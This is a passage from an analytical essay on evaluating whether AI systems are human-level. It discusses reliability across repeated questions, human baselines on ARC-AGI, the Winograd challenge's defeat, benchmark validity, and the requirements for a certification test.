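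The filter is also weaker than it sounds, because questions that models almost always get right had a good chance of getting in. If all five models answer a question correctly 97% of the time, the chance of at least one error in twenty answers is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. On many of these questions, the same models would score better on a second try even if they hadn't changed. This is one reason for caution about the "significant progress" over six months that Google reports in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM reliability*, although the newer models may well be better too.

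The questions also cover easy tasks unevenly. Thirteen families of questions test obeying constraints, three test basic arithmetic, and none test analogy, although analogy was one of the 23 abilities. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also running a public competition for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and that it expects to use winning entries in later versions. Those versions will therefore have the same bias towards questions that models fail.

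GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and getting all sixteen answers right in 92.4% of families. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, with Gemini 4 Carbon lowest of the five at 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the stricter measure, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. When one success in the repeated attempts was enough, however, the top five solved every family and all 18 models solved at least 98.5%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between this score and the all-sixteen score the Family Reliability Gap. It ranges from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1.

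Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Some of this imbalance arises because 58% of the questions include an image, but the figures imply that models erred at least about twice as often on those questions as on the rest. Letting models reason for longer also helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

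People did less well against the models than the exam's name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers the seeds in the final exam, one of the four raters was wrong on about 37% of them. The top models scored 96% to 98%, although their scores include the variants and the raters' don't. The raters' lower score is more surprising because Kelly and colleagues had selected seeds for human success as well as model failure. The exam is good evidence that models are less reliable than their single-attempt scores suggest, but not that the best models are less reliable than people, since nobody has published how often a person gets all sixteen right.

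### Sixteen correct answers in a row

If a model has a chance p of answering correctly and its attempts are independent, the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row is p¹⁶. A model that is right 98% of the time would therefore pass only about 72% of families, even if its errors were random and it had no particular weakness. A person who was right 90.8% of the time would pass about 21%, close to the score of the weakest model.

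The leading models did considerably better than this calculation predicts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it predicts about 70% (0.978¹⁶), but the reported score is 92.4%. For a model with a single-attempt score of 97%, roughly the middle of the top five, it predicts 61%, but the top five averaged 85.8%. The single-attempt scores determine the total number of mistakes, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. The table shows how Astra's errors would be distributed among its 2,176 answers (16 in each of 136 families).

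| GPT-6.2 Astra | If errors were independent | Implied by the reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 2,176 | 48 | 48 |
| Families with at least one wrong answer | 41 | 10 |
| Wrong answers in each of those families | 1.2 | 4.6 |

Astra's 48 errors fall in about ten of the 41 families, with between four and five errors in each. Random slips would be spread more thinly, so something about those families gives it trouble. But it still answers about 70% of their questions correctly. A model that couldn't count objects or follow a path at all would do far worse, unless the possible answers were few enough to guess. Astra seems to have the ability but lose it under particular conditions. The totals don't show whether it misreads one of the four layouts nearly every time or answers inconsistently on all four.

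Clustering also changes how errors affect long jobs. Rojas warns that a model with a small error rate can fail most jobs that have many steps. If errors were independent and the model got each step right 98% of the time, a job with 35 or more steps would be more likely to fail than succeed. If errors cluster, most long jobs will go better than that because they don't involve the model's weak spots. A job that depends on one of those weak spots will fail repeatedly, so rerunning it won't help much.

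### How much a failure should change the odds

Mercier (2026) found that people can accurately predict someone's performance in arithmetic from information about that person, and that their predictions are consistent with a rational Bayesian model. The same reasoning works for a machine if the probabilities are based on how machines perform. As with the olympiad medals, we multiply the odds by a ratio, which is how many times likelier the failure is if the ability is missing than if it is present.

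The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be able or unable to count, which puts the odds at 1 to 1. We test it on a word with the letters typed separately. A model that can't count would fail 90% of the time, and one that can would fail 2% of the time. Failure is 45 times as likely without the ability, so if the model fails, the odds that it can't count become 45 to 1, which is a probability of 45/46, or about 98%.

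If the word is given in fragments instead, a model that can't count still fails 90% of the time, but one that can count might fail 60% of the time because it doesn't know the spelling. An observer can't tell these failures apart. Failure is only 1.5 times as likely without the ability to count, so it raises the probability that the ability is missing from 50% to 60% (1.5/2.5), which is hardly worth reporting.

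Repeating the test doesn't necessarily help, because the model receives the word in the same fragments every time. Ten independent failures on fragmented words would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and we could again be 98% sure. But a model that fails the first attempt because it doesn't know the spelling will probably fail the next nine for the same reason, so we would still be only about 60% sure. One failure with the letters separated is stronger evidence than any number of failures on the original question.

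The starting odds matter as well. If a model has already counted chairs, coins and words correctly, we might put the odds that it can't count at 1 to 9. The failure with separated letters then raises the odds to 45 to 9, or 83%, while the failure with fragments raises them only to 1.5 to 9, or 14%. A critic who had seen only the mistake and a user who had seen the model count correctly all day could therefore reasonably disagree about the same failure.

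### Conditions for a failure that counts

A failure is strong evidence of a missing ability when a system that had the ability would be very unlikely to fail in the same way. So the failure has to persist when testers change everything incidental to the task. They should reword the question and supply the same information in another format, such as separated letters or a clearer image. They should also let the model reason for longer and give it the tools it would normally have. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, obtained with different harnesses, show how much the tools can matter.

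If a model counts letters correctly only after one of these changes, such as being allowed to run code, it can do the task with the code tool but not alone. A tester who makes several changes at once learns that the ability was there but not which obstacle caused the earlier failure.

People also have to succeed when they get the same input as the model. If a photograph is too small for a person to count the mugs in it, a model's wrong count is not evidence about whether the model is human-level. People should follow the same rules as the model, including the same answer format and number of attempts, and testers should publish people's errors instead of treating them as slips.

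The errors on images in *Humanity's First Exam* meet some of these conditions, because extra reasoning removes few of them. They don't meet the most important one, because the leading models often get the same families of questions right. A better candidate is counting tangled loops, which is part of a test of rope tracing and other visual tasks by Zhang and colleagues. Six models at their highest effort settings each tried the same five questions and got none of the thirty answers right, while three people made no mistakes on those questions. GPT-5.5, the best of the six overall, scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task.

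Those models date from July 2026 or earlier, so the result doesn't show what current ones lack. Zhang and colleagues blame the models' inability to look at an image again. Testers could check this by giving a current model a tool that enlarges any part of the picture, letting it use the tool without limit, and drawing the loops in several styles. If it then counted the loops correctly, the older failures would have come from being limited to a single look. If it still got nearly all of them wrong while people got the same pictures right, a missing ability would be by far the most likely explanation.

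## Compared with which people, on which tasks, under which conditions

A system's failure on an easy task counts against it only if people succeed at the task, which depends on who takes the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra, far above the average expert. But suppose ten experts try each question, and the human side gets the point if at least two of them are right. If each expert has an independent 70% chance on every question, the human score is 99.99%, and Astra's same 96% is now below it.

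A real panel would score lower than that, because some questions are too hard for nearly everyone. ARC Prize does use the two-person rule to choose its puzzles, and the rule is one of at least five human standards in use.

| Human standard | Who uses it | A system just short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Mialon and colleagues, for GAIA | Does worse than a typical person |
| Well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | May still beat most adults |
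| Skilled professional | Patwardhan and colleagues, for GDPval | May beat nearly everyone outside the profession |
| Top tenth of a profession | Morris and colleagues, for their "Expert" level | May beat almost nine professionals in ten |
| At least two of those tested | ARC Prize | May beat most of the people tested |

Falling short shows that a system is worse than a typical person only when the standard is the one in the first row. The standards in the lower rows suit other purposes, such as deciding whom to hire, and critics are wrong to report a failure to meet one of them as a failure to meet the first.

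### How ARC Prize built its human baselines

For the second version of its puzzles, ARC Prize tested 400 people on 1,417 candidate tasks, with nine or ten people trying each. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the designers kept only the tasks that at least two people solved within two attempts. ARC Prize then listed human scores of 100% for "at least 2 humans" and 60% for the average participant.

The 100% figure mostly reflects how the tasks were chosen, since the test kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. It is also much easier to reach than it sounds. If nine people each had an independent 60% chance of solving each task, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least two of them solved any given task, even before the designers dropped any. Nobody scores AI the same way, by crediting it with every task that any two of ten models can solve.

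The gap between the two human scores is wide enough to hold some well-known AI results.

| Test | Average person | At least two people | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 98% | 75.7% (o3-preview) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | 100% | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | about 48% (OpenAI's estimate) | 100% | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness) |

All three AI scores are above the human figures in the first column and below those in the second. Some of the comparisons are inexact. On the first version, for example, people took public tasks and o3-preview took private ones. The two human figures in the last row measure different things.

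ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation recruited members of the public, with a mix of ages, jobs, incomes and education, for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Staff never mentioned ARC Prize or AI. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen. The page lists 458 participants, while the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives the number as 486. If ten people tried a game that only one in five adults could finish, there would be a 62% chance that at least two of them finished it, which is enough to pass the two-person rule.

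ARC Prize has published human results for its 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players completed the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. All ten players finished the easiest game, and two of twelve finished one of the hardest. So "humans can solve 100%" means that at least one of the people who tried each game could finish it, and usually several could.

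The 48% figure comes from OpenAI's July 2026 article about the harness settings that held back GPT-5.6 Sol. The article gives it in one sentence, as an estimate for "the average human tester" based on ARC Prize's gameplay logs, and doesn't show the calculation. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, since its model had just scored 38.3% on the same games. But 48% is plausible given a completion rate of 42%. It also falls within the range of 40% to 80% that momom2, a critic on a web forum, had roughly estimated for the average person from the published graphs.

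The figure measures efficiency, not the share of games finished. Suppose ten people play a game with five levels, and everyone who completes a level takes the same number of moves. Four people finish and score 100%. Six stop after level three and score 40%, because later levels carry more weight. The average is 64%, even though the game counts as solved by humans. Differences in the number of moves lower the average further, because a player who takes 50% more moves than the baseline scores 44% for that level, while a player who takes very few moves can't score more than 100% for the game.

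The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it. ARC Prize uses the median number of moves those people took. Until April 2026 it used the second-best player's count, but it dropped that method partly because one lucky early choice could set the standard for everyone else. An AI system that scores 100% has therefore at least matched the median successful player on every level of every game, which a typical tester does not come close to doing.

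In the run in which Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, it averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level, according to R&D World. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity" in a comment that OpenAI published. But Astra was well past parity with the people tested, since a typical successful player would beat the median on only about half of the levels. Even Astra's 62.7% with the less generous harness is above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for people, although Astra played harder games.

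The human figures may understate what the testers could do. Testers had 20 minutes per game before staff asked them to wrap up, but according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed had given up. The $5 bonus for each solved game made it sensible to abandon a hard game and look for an easier one. The foundation discarded the sessions of people who did this most openly, but the remaining failures still include some by people who didn't care to solve the game, as well as those by people who couldn't.

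### Most baselines are worse

ARC Prize was careful here by the standards of the field, and it released every step of those 342 plays so that others could check its work. Many benchmark designers test no people. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce language-model benchmarks, found a human baseline in 146 papers and none in 305.

Existing human baselines are often poor. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviews 115 of them and turns its recommendations into a checklist for designing, running and reporting such studies. Romero and colleagues, a group that includes Kevin Wei, list common faults such as small samples, samples of whoever was easy to find, different sets of questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. Leaving out the uncertainty matters most when the sample is small. If two of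 twelve testers finish a game, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among people like them runs from 2% to 48%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for much of the information that is usually missing. Developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and model versions of the test. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

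Better reporting doesn't settle whom to recruit. Romero and colleagues want to replace convenient samples with the population of the whole world. They would rate a question by the share p of all living people who could answer it, using the scale

L = −log_B(p)

On a logarithmic scale with base B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Nobody can test a random sample of humanity, so the researchers give a language model the success rate and a description of a known group, such as 15-year-olds who took an international school test, and ask it to estimate the rate for everyone.

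They tested the method by having models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by three or four percentage points, compared with about seven when using the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true rates was 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates. The adjustment therefore lost information on the more varied test, and extrapolating to the whole world is a much bigger step than extrapolating from part of a sample to the rest. The idea of a common scale is sound, but these numbers shouldn't yet be used to decide whether a system is human-level.

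For some tasks the choice of people may matter less. In the tests for *ARC-AGI-2*, none of the demographic characteristics that participants reported was clearly related to their performance. ARC Prize takes this as a sign that the puzzles measure general problem solving rather than schooling. But all the participants were willing to spend an afternoon on puzzles, so the finding is weak evidence about people who aren't.

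### Whether physical and social tasks belong

Romero and colleagues used only plain-text questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left physical skill out of their definition. Leaving it out makes sense because, if lifting a pot counted, a system's intelligence score could rise when an engineer fitted it with a better wrist.

But leaving out physical tasks also biases the test. People do a great deal of thinking with objects, such as when they pack a van so that the fragile boxes survive or work out why a door sticks. A standard made up of typed questions favours systems that learned from text, and it would let a developer announce human-level AI that couldn't plan everyday tasks in a kitchen, which most people who heard the announcement would expect it to be able to do.

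A test can include physical tasks without grading the hardware by having a person operate the same robot. After some practice with the controls, the operator would see only what the robot's cameras show and move only the joints the system can move. GPT-6 Astra's five failed attempts with the pot would count against its intelligence only if the operator could lift the pot, because that would rule out the grippers as the cause. Delays in the remote controls could still put the operator at a disadvantage.

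Social tasks such as negotiating a rent, calming an angry customer and teaching a child fractions don't require a body, since they can all be done by text or telephone. They are also intellectual tasks by any ordinary understanding, and Burnell and colleagues count social cognition among their ten faculties. They are hard to score because the result depends on another person, who may behave differently when she knows she is dealing with a machine. A pupil, for example, might work less hard for a machine tutor. If testers hide the machine's identity, the task becomes partly a Turing test, and if they reveal it, they measure the pupil's attitude along with the tutor's skill. Running the test both ways would separate the pupil's attitude from the tutor's skill. Social results should have wide margins of error because of these scoring problems, but they should still be included.

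### Time, practice and money

Changing only the time limit can change whether AI systems or humans score higher. In *RE-Bench* (2024), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared AI agents with 61 experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, which on its own would have suggested that the agents were superhuman researchers. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

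Those agents used models from 2024, so the result is out of date as a guide to who is ahead. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. On the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects, newer systems did no worse on projects that took people longer. To find out which pattern applies, testers need to report scores at several time limits.

In ARC-AGI-3, people and machines faced different limits. People could make as many moves as they liked but had to stop after 30 minutes. Models had no time limit, but the foundation cut them off after five times the human baseline of moves on a level. Pausing to think therefore used up a person's session time but did not lower a model's score.

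Prior practice is harder to match between people and models. ARC Prize counts only a person's first run at a game, and in its early trials it excluded online players' data from official scoring because some might have played before logging in. It can't check a model's history in the same way. Anyone can now train a model on the 25 public games and their human replays, or on thousands of imitations. The private games use different mechanics, which limits how much such practice helps, but a person who had played thousands of similar games would not count as a first-time player.

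The cost gap between Astra and people depends on the human standard used. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game. A tester who was paid $130 for nine games, plus $5 for each success, cost about $17 a game, a twentieth as much. But a single tester finishes only 42% of the public games. Reaching the human "100%" takes the whole panel of ten, which costs about $165 a game, roughly half as much as Astra. Most of the human cost is payment for attendance. For the second version, ARC Prize reported a human cost of $17 per task but thought the real limit was between $2 and $5.

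Raising a model's reasoning effort can also lower the total bill. With the Standard harness, ARC Prize paid $48,090 for Astra's run at medium reasoning effort and $26,098 for its run at maximum effort, which scored 24 percentage points higher. At maximum effort, the model solved the games in fewer moves, so it needed fewer requests.

### Whether a harness that preserves memory is outside help

A harness that keeps Astra's reasoning between moves raises its score from 62.7% to 99.9%. This could mean that the test finally measured the whole system, or that the system had help. ARC Prize began with the second view. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, argued that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding", and the foundation kept harnesses off the official ranking. It had evidence for this view from researchers at Duke University, who built a harness while looking at three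 of the public games. On one game they hadn't seen, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0%. The 97.1% probably reflects some of the researchers' intelligence as well as the model's.

OpenAI's settings are a different kind of help, because they don't tell the model how to play. OpenAI says that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning and to summarise long conversations, and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex work this way for everyone. Noqta, a technology blog, reports that François Chollet makes the same distinction, between harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and general settings that any customer can switch on. In its own report, the foundation also expected the best general ideas to move from harnesses into the models, as had already happened with step-by-step reasoning.

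People remember their thoughts from one move to the next, including those they didn't write down. The memory-preserving harness is therefore fairer than the Standard harness for comparing a system with people, provided that it is the same for every task and contains no advice about the test. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because each company designs its own memory features, which could cause a difference in scores. ARC Prize now reports both results separately, on the grounds that each is useful for a different question.

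The conditions still don't match exactly, and this time the difference favors the model. It can reread an exact record of earlier boards until the harness condenses it, while the human testers worked without external tools and had to remember what they had seen. A closer comparison would give people a notepad and a button for replaying their earlier moves, which would probably raise the human baseline.

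## What a positive certificate would require

A machine can match people on a test taken under the same conditions without having the ability the test was meant to detect. This happened with the Winograd schema challenge, which researchers designed in 2010 as a test of common sense. Language models had nearly reached the human score by the end of 2019.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a replacement for the Turing test because a program in free conversation can use jokes and evasions to avoid answering questions. Each of his questions has one right answer, which is obvious to an adult. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big", and the system has to say which object "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Every question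 has two versions like these, and the examiner picks one at random. A trick such as always choosing the first noun is right for one version and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern gave rules for writing the test's questions. They rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" because pills can't be pregnant, so a program could answer without reading the rest of the sentence. They called good schemas "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge amount of text would probably not help much. They expected that a system would need knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life to pass. But they claimed only that a system that passed would be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people.

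Six systems entered the only Winograd schema contest, in 2016, and the best answered 58% of the questions correctly. The organisers awarded no prize and cancelled the second round, according to NYU's web page for the contest, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences with a language model trained on similar questions. By November another team had reached 90.1%. People score about 95%.

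*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which two of the challenge's designers co-wrote, concludes that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. The designers had assumed that because people use their knowledge of trophies and suitcases to answer, a machine would have to do the same. Word associations also unintentionally give away the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. If a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people talk about repairing roofs and not trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that scores fell sharply when they marked more strictly and controlled for such clues and for the models' training.

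Other researchers had predicted this. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no progress on understanding. Two months later, Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system.

A high score on these sentences left open whether a system has common sense, although the designers had hoped it would settle the question. The test's defeat doesn't show that language models lack common sense, either. Elazar's experiments covered systems trained specifically for the task, so they are weak evidence about the general models that came later.

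### Models that can only draw grids

Small models trained only on ARC puzzles now do well on the first version, even though the puzzles seem harder to beat this way, because each has its own rule and comes with only a few examples. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. Its vocabulary consists of the ten colours and four markers, such as one for the start of a new row, so it can't read or write words. After a little over four hours of training and testing on one graphics processor, it had solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks, with two guesses at each.

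The average person scored 64.2% on public tasks from the same benchmark. By that standard, a program that can only draw coloured grids outscores a typical human on a test intended to detect general intelligence. On ARC-AGI-2, the program solved about 17% of tasks, while the average participant solved 60%.

The model had trained on the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, though not on the answers. It had also trained on recoloured, rotated and reflected copies of its training grids. People see the example pairs too, but they don't spend hours practising on variations first.

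The Tiny Recursive Model is even smaller, with seven million parameters. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a public copy that scored 40% on the 400 public evaluation tasks. The model receives an identification number with each puzzle, and its score fell to zero when the researchers replaced the correct number with a blank or a random one.

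*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that such models don't see a puzzle's examples during the test, because they have already trained on them. The number is then the model's only link to the examples, which probably explains the result. A person who saw the final grid without any examples would score zero too, so the result doesn't show that the model failed to learn the rules. It does suggest that the model can't attempt a new puzzle until somebody trains it again.

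These small models work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, which is what ARC tests, but this doesn't show that they can learn other things.

### Whether a score means what its name suggests

A benchmark lacks construct validity when its score isn't good evidence about what it is meant to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, is an example. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but an unbiased model that reasons badly might give the same answer.

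*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) checked for such problems by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks that measure different things should agree less. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, agreed better with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as rankings within each group agreed with each other.

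Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Part of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge could come from a general factor like the one Krakauer found, which Desai and colleagues did not remove. Still, ten multiple-choice tests with different names may measure far fewer than ten abilities.

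Few benchmark designers check this. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. 17% drew at least some of their tasks at random, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

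Choosing test material for convenience can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. The review gives the example of a benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

### Fixing the claim before the test

These failures suggest that examiners should write down the human standard and the range of tasks before they test whether a system is human-level. Otherwise someone can choose the standard after seeing the score. The Winograd designers required "near human levels of success", presumably close to 100%. When a system scored 90.1% and people scored 95%, whether it had passed depended on how large a gap "near" allowed.

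Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was certified under only one of five kinds of definition, the one based on task performance. One author did all the scoring, so other judges might reach different verdicts, but the exercise shows how much the verdict can depend on the choice of definition, which the original claim doesn't mention.

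The range of tasks also has to match what people care about. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer imagines a company that measures how well it protects employees by the number of reported injuries. The company's easiest way to get a perfect score is to have nobody do any work.

Once they have fixed the range, examiners should draw tasks from it at random and keep them secret from the developers. Without random sampling, the score depends on which tasks the designers prefer, and a model that has already seen the tasks may answer from memory. Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* that their model solved 96.1% of the training tasks and 21.7% of the evaluation tasks. The evaluation tasks may be harder, but a gap that large shows that a score on practised material can be a poor guide to performance on new tasks.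 *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a model trained on all 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, including the answers. Its score on those tasks would not show whether it can solve new ones.

Keeping a test secret also protects it less the more it is reused. If developers submit one system after another to the same hidden test and keep whichever scores best, they gradually fit their methods to that test, even if nobody has seen a question. Each certificate therefore needs a fresh sample of questions.

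### Breadth and learning

The examiners should set a minimum score for each ability, not just for the average, because a system can have a high average and still score zero on one ability. They should also test each ability in several formats, so that skill at one format doesn't raise the scores for every ability. Burnell and colleagues recommend mixing multiple-choice with open questions, text with other media, and single-step with multi-step tasks.

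Some of the tasks should require the system to learn during the test. Otherwise, examiners can mistake a large stock of skills for the ability to acquire new ones. They could invent a game or an office procedure, give a person and the system the same instructions and the same amount of practice, and compare how much each improves. Kocijan and colleagues similarly suggest that a better test of common sense might ask a system to carry out a new task from verbal instructions. The system could retrain itself during practice, but its developers could not retrain it.

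### How many passes are enough

We can turn the earlier calculation about straight passes into a general bound. A system that fails a share p of the tasks in the agreed range passes n random ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 59 passes and no failures, the bound is just under 5%, and with 299 it is just under 1%. A system that fails once or twice needs a longer test to support the same claim.

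| Failures seen | Tasks needed for "below 5%" | Tasks needed for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The bound holds only for the range of tasks that the examiners sampled. If Cognizant's model had solved 299 random ARC-AGI-1 tasks without a mistake, we could say that it fails fewer than 1% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. We could not say that even about ARC-AGI-2, where the actual model fails more than 80% of tasks. Kocijan and colleagues make this point about their own challenge. A hundred sentences are more than enough to distinguish a system that guesses from one that answers as people do, but they can't cover all of common sense. Only one schema in the collection involves reasoning about what one person thinks another person knows.

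The trials must also be independent. Several variants of one question may all test the same weakness, as GPT-6.2 Astra's clustered errors on *Humanity's First Exam* suggest, so examiners should count them as one trial, or at most a few.

If the certificate covers ten abilities and each has to meet the 5% bound separately, the shortest possible test has 590 tasks, 59 per ability, with no failures allowed. But this test would reject good systems. A system that fails only 1% of tasks has a 55% chance of getting all 59 right for one ability, and about a 0.3% chance of doing so for all ten. With 1,810 tasks, 181 per ability, the examiners could allow up to four failures per ability and still claim a failure rate below 5%, and the same system would pass all ten parts about 69% of the time.

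A certificate should also require repeated attempts at the same task, to show whether a success was luck. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) explains that ARC allows two guesses partly because some puzzles are ambiguous. But a system with an independent 50% chance of being right on each guess would score 75%. Voting also raises scores. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that the Tiny Recursive Model scored 29.25% when it answered each puzzle once, compared with 40% when it answered 1,000 altered versions of it and took the most common answer. Voting is a legitimate method, but examiners should report how many attempts went into each answer and what share of tasks the system gets right on every attempt.

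### Searching for failures

Random tasks are a poor way to find rare weaknesses. If a system fails on one kind of task that makes up a thousandth of the range, a test of 299 random tasks will miss it 74% of the time. A certificate also needs a period in which outsiders deliberately look for easy tasks that the system gets wrong. Outsiders should do this because the developers have probably already fixed the weaknesses they thought of.

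Examiners would use the searchers' findings to look for missing abilities, not to estimate a failure rate, because the searchers keep only failures. Before the search starts, the examiners would have to decide how long it will last and which findings would lead them to refuse the certificate.

Searchers should be able to ask follow-up questions, which a fixed test doesn't allow. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and others suggested that systems taking the Winograd challenge should have to explain their answers. The challenge's designers left this out because they had no clear way to mark explanations. Later models that chose the right answer often couldn't pick the right explanation from a list. Leaving out explanations made the test easier to mark but a pass less convincing. A search by outsiders is harder to mark, because people have to judge what it finds.

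### Naming the system and running the test again

The examiners have to state exactly what they tested, including the model version, its harness and tools, and the number of copies that worked together. Otherwise people may credit one system with the work of several. Cognizant's best score on ARC-AGI-1, about 80%, came from eight models combined, while one model alone scored 76%.

A second team should then run the test on the same system with fresh tasks, to catch mistakes and bias in the first team's work. This is possible only if the system is still available. Jones and Bergen could not use GPT-4.5 in their longer Turing test because it was no longer available. The Tiny Recursive Model was easier to check because ARC Prize had published a copy. Roye-Azar and colleagues confirmed its score, then found how much the score depended on voting and on the identification numbers.

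### Whether the list is practical, and who would pass

Researchers have already met most of these requirements separately, or come close.

| Requirement | Closest example so far |
|---|---|
| Human standard and range of tasks fixed beforehand | The plan by Burnell and colleagues to test a representative sample of adults |
| Random tasks that developers haven't seen | ARC-AGI-3's private games, which are unseen but not a random sample of anything |
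| A minimum for each ability | The separate scores for ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, which sets no minimum |
| Learning during the test | ARC-AGI-3's games without instructions |
| Repeated trials | The sixteen answers per family in *Humanity's First Exam* |
| A search for failures by outsiders | Google's public competition for questions that models get wrong |
| Disclosed system and harness | ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra |
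| Independent replication | The tests of the Tiny Recursive Model by Roye-Azar and colleagues |

Combining them would be expensive, mainly because people have to take the test too. If ten people tried each of the 1,810 tasks and needed ten minutes per task, the human baseline would take about 3,000 hours. If the tasks were as long as those in GDPval, which took professionals 404 minutes on average, it would take about 122,000 hours, or roughly 60 years of full-time work for one person. A large AI company could pay for that, but few universities could. Rohrer lists low cost among the seven properties of a good AGI benchmark, and a test this expensive would be hard to repeat for every new model.

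Even with unlimited money, examiners could not produce a complete list of intellectual tasks, so they could certify a system only for a stated list, such as computer work in 44 occupations. Even if that list were very long, the certificate would not cover tasks outside it.

Most people would fail the full set of requirements. Someone who answers 95% of Winograd questions correctly, which is about the usual human rate, has about a 5% chance of getting 59 right in a row. So the examiners should test whether the system does about as well as people on the same tasks, instead of demanding a failure rate below 5% where people fail more often than that. If both succeed 95% of the time, a test with about 235 tasks on each side has an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the system is no more than five percentage points worse.

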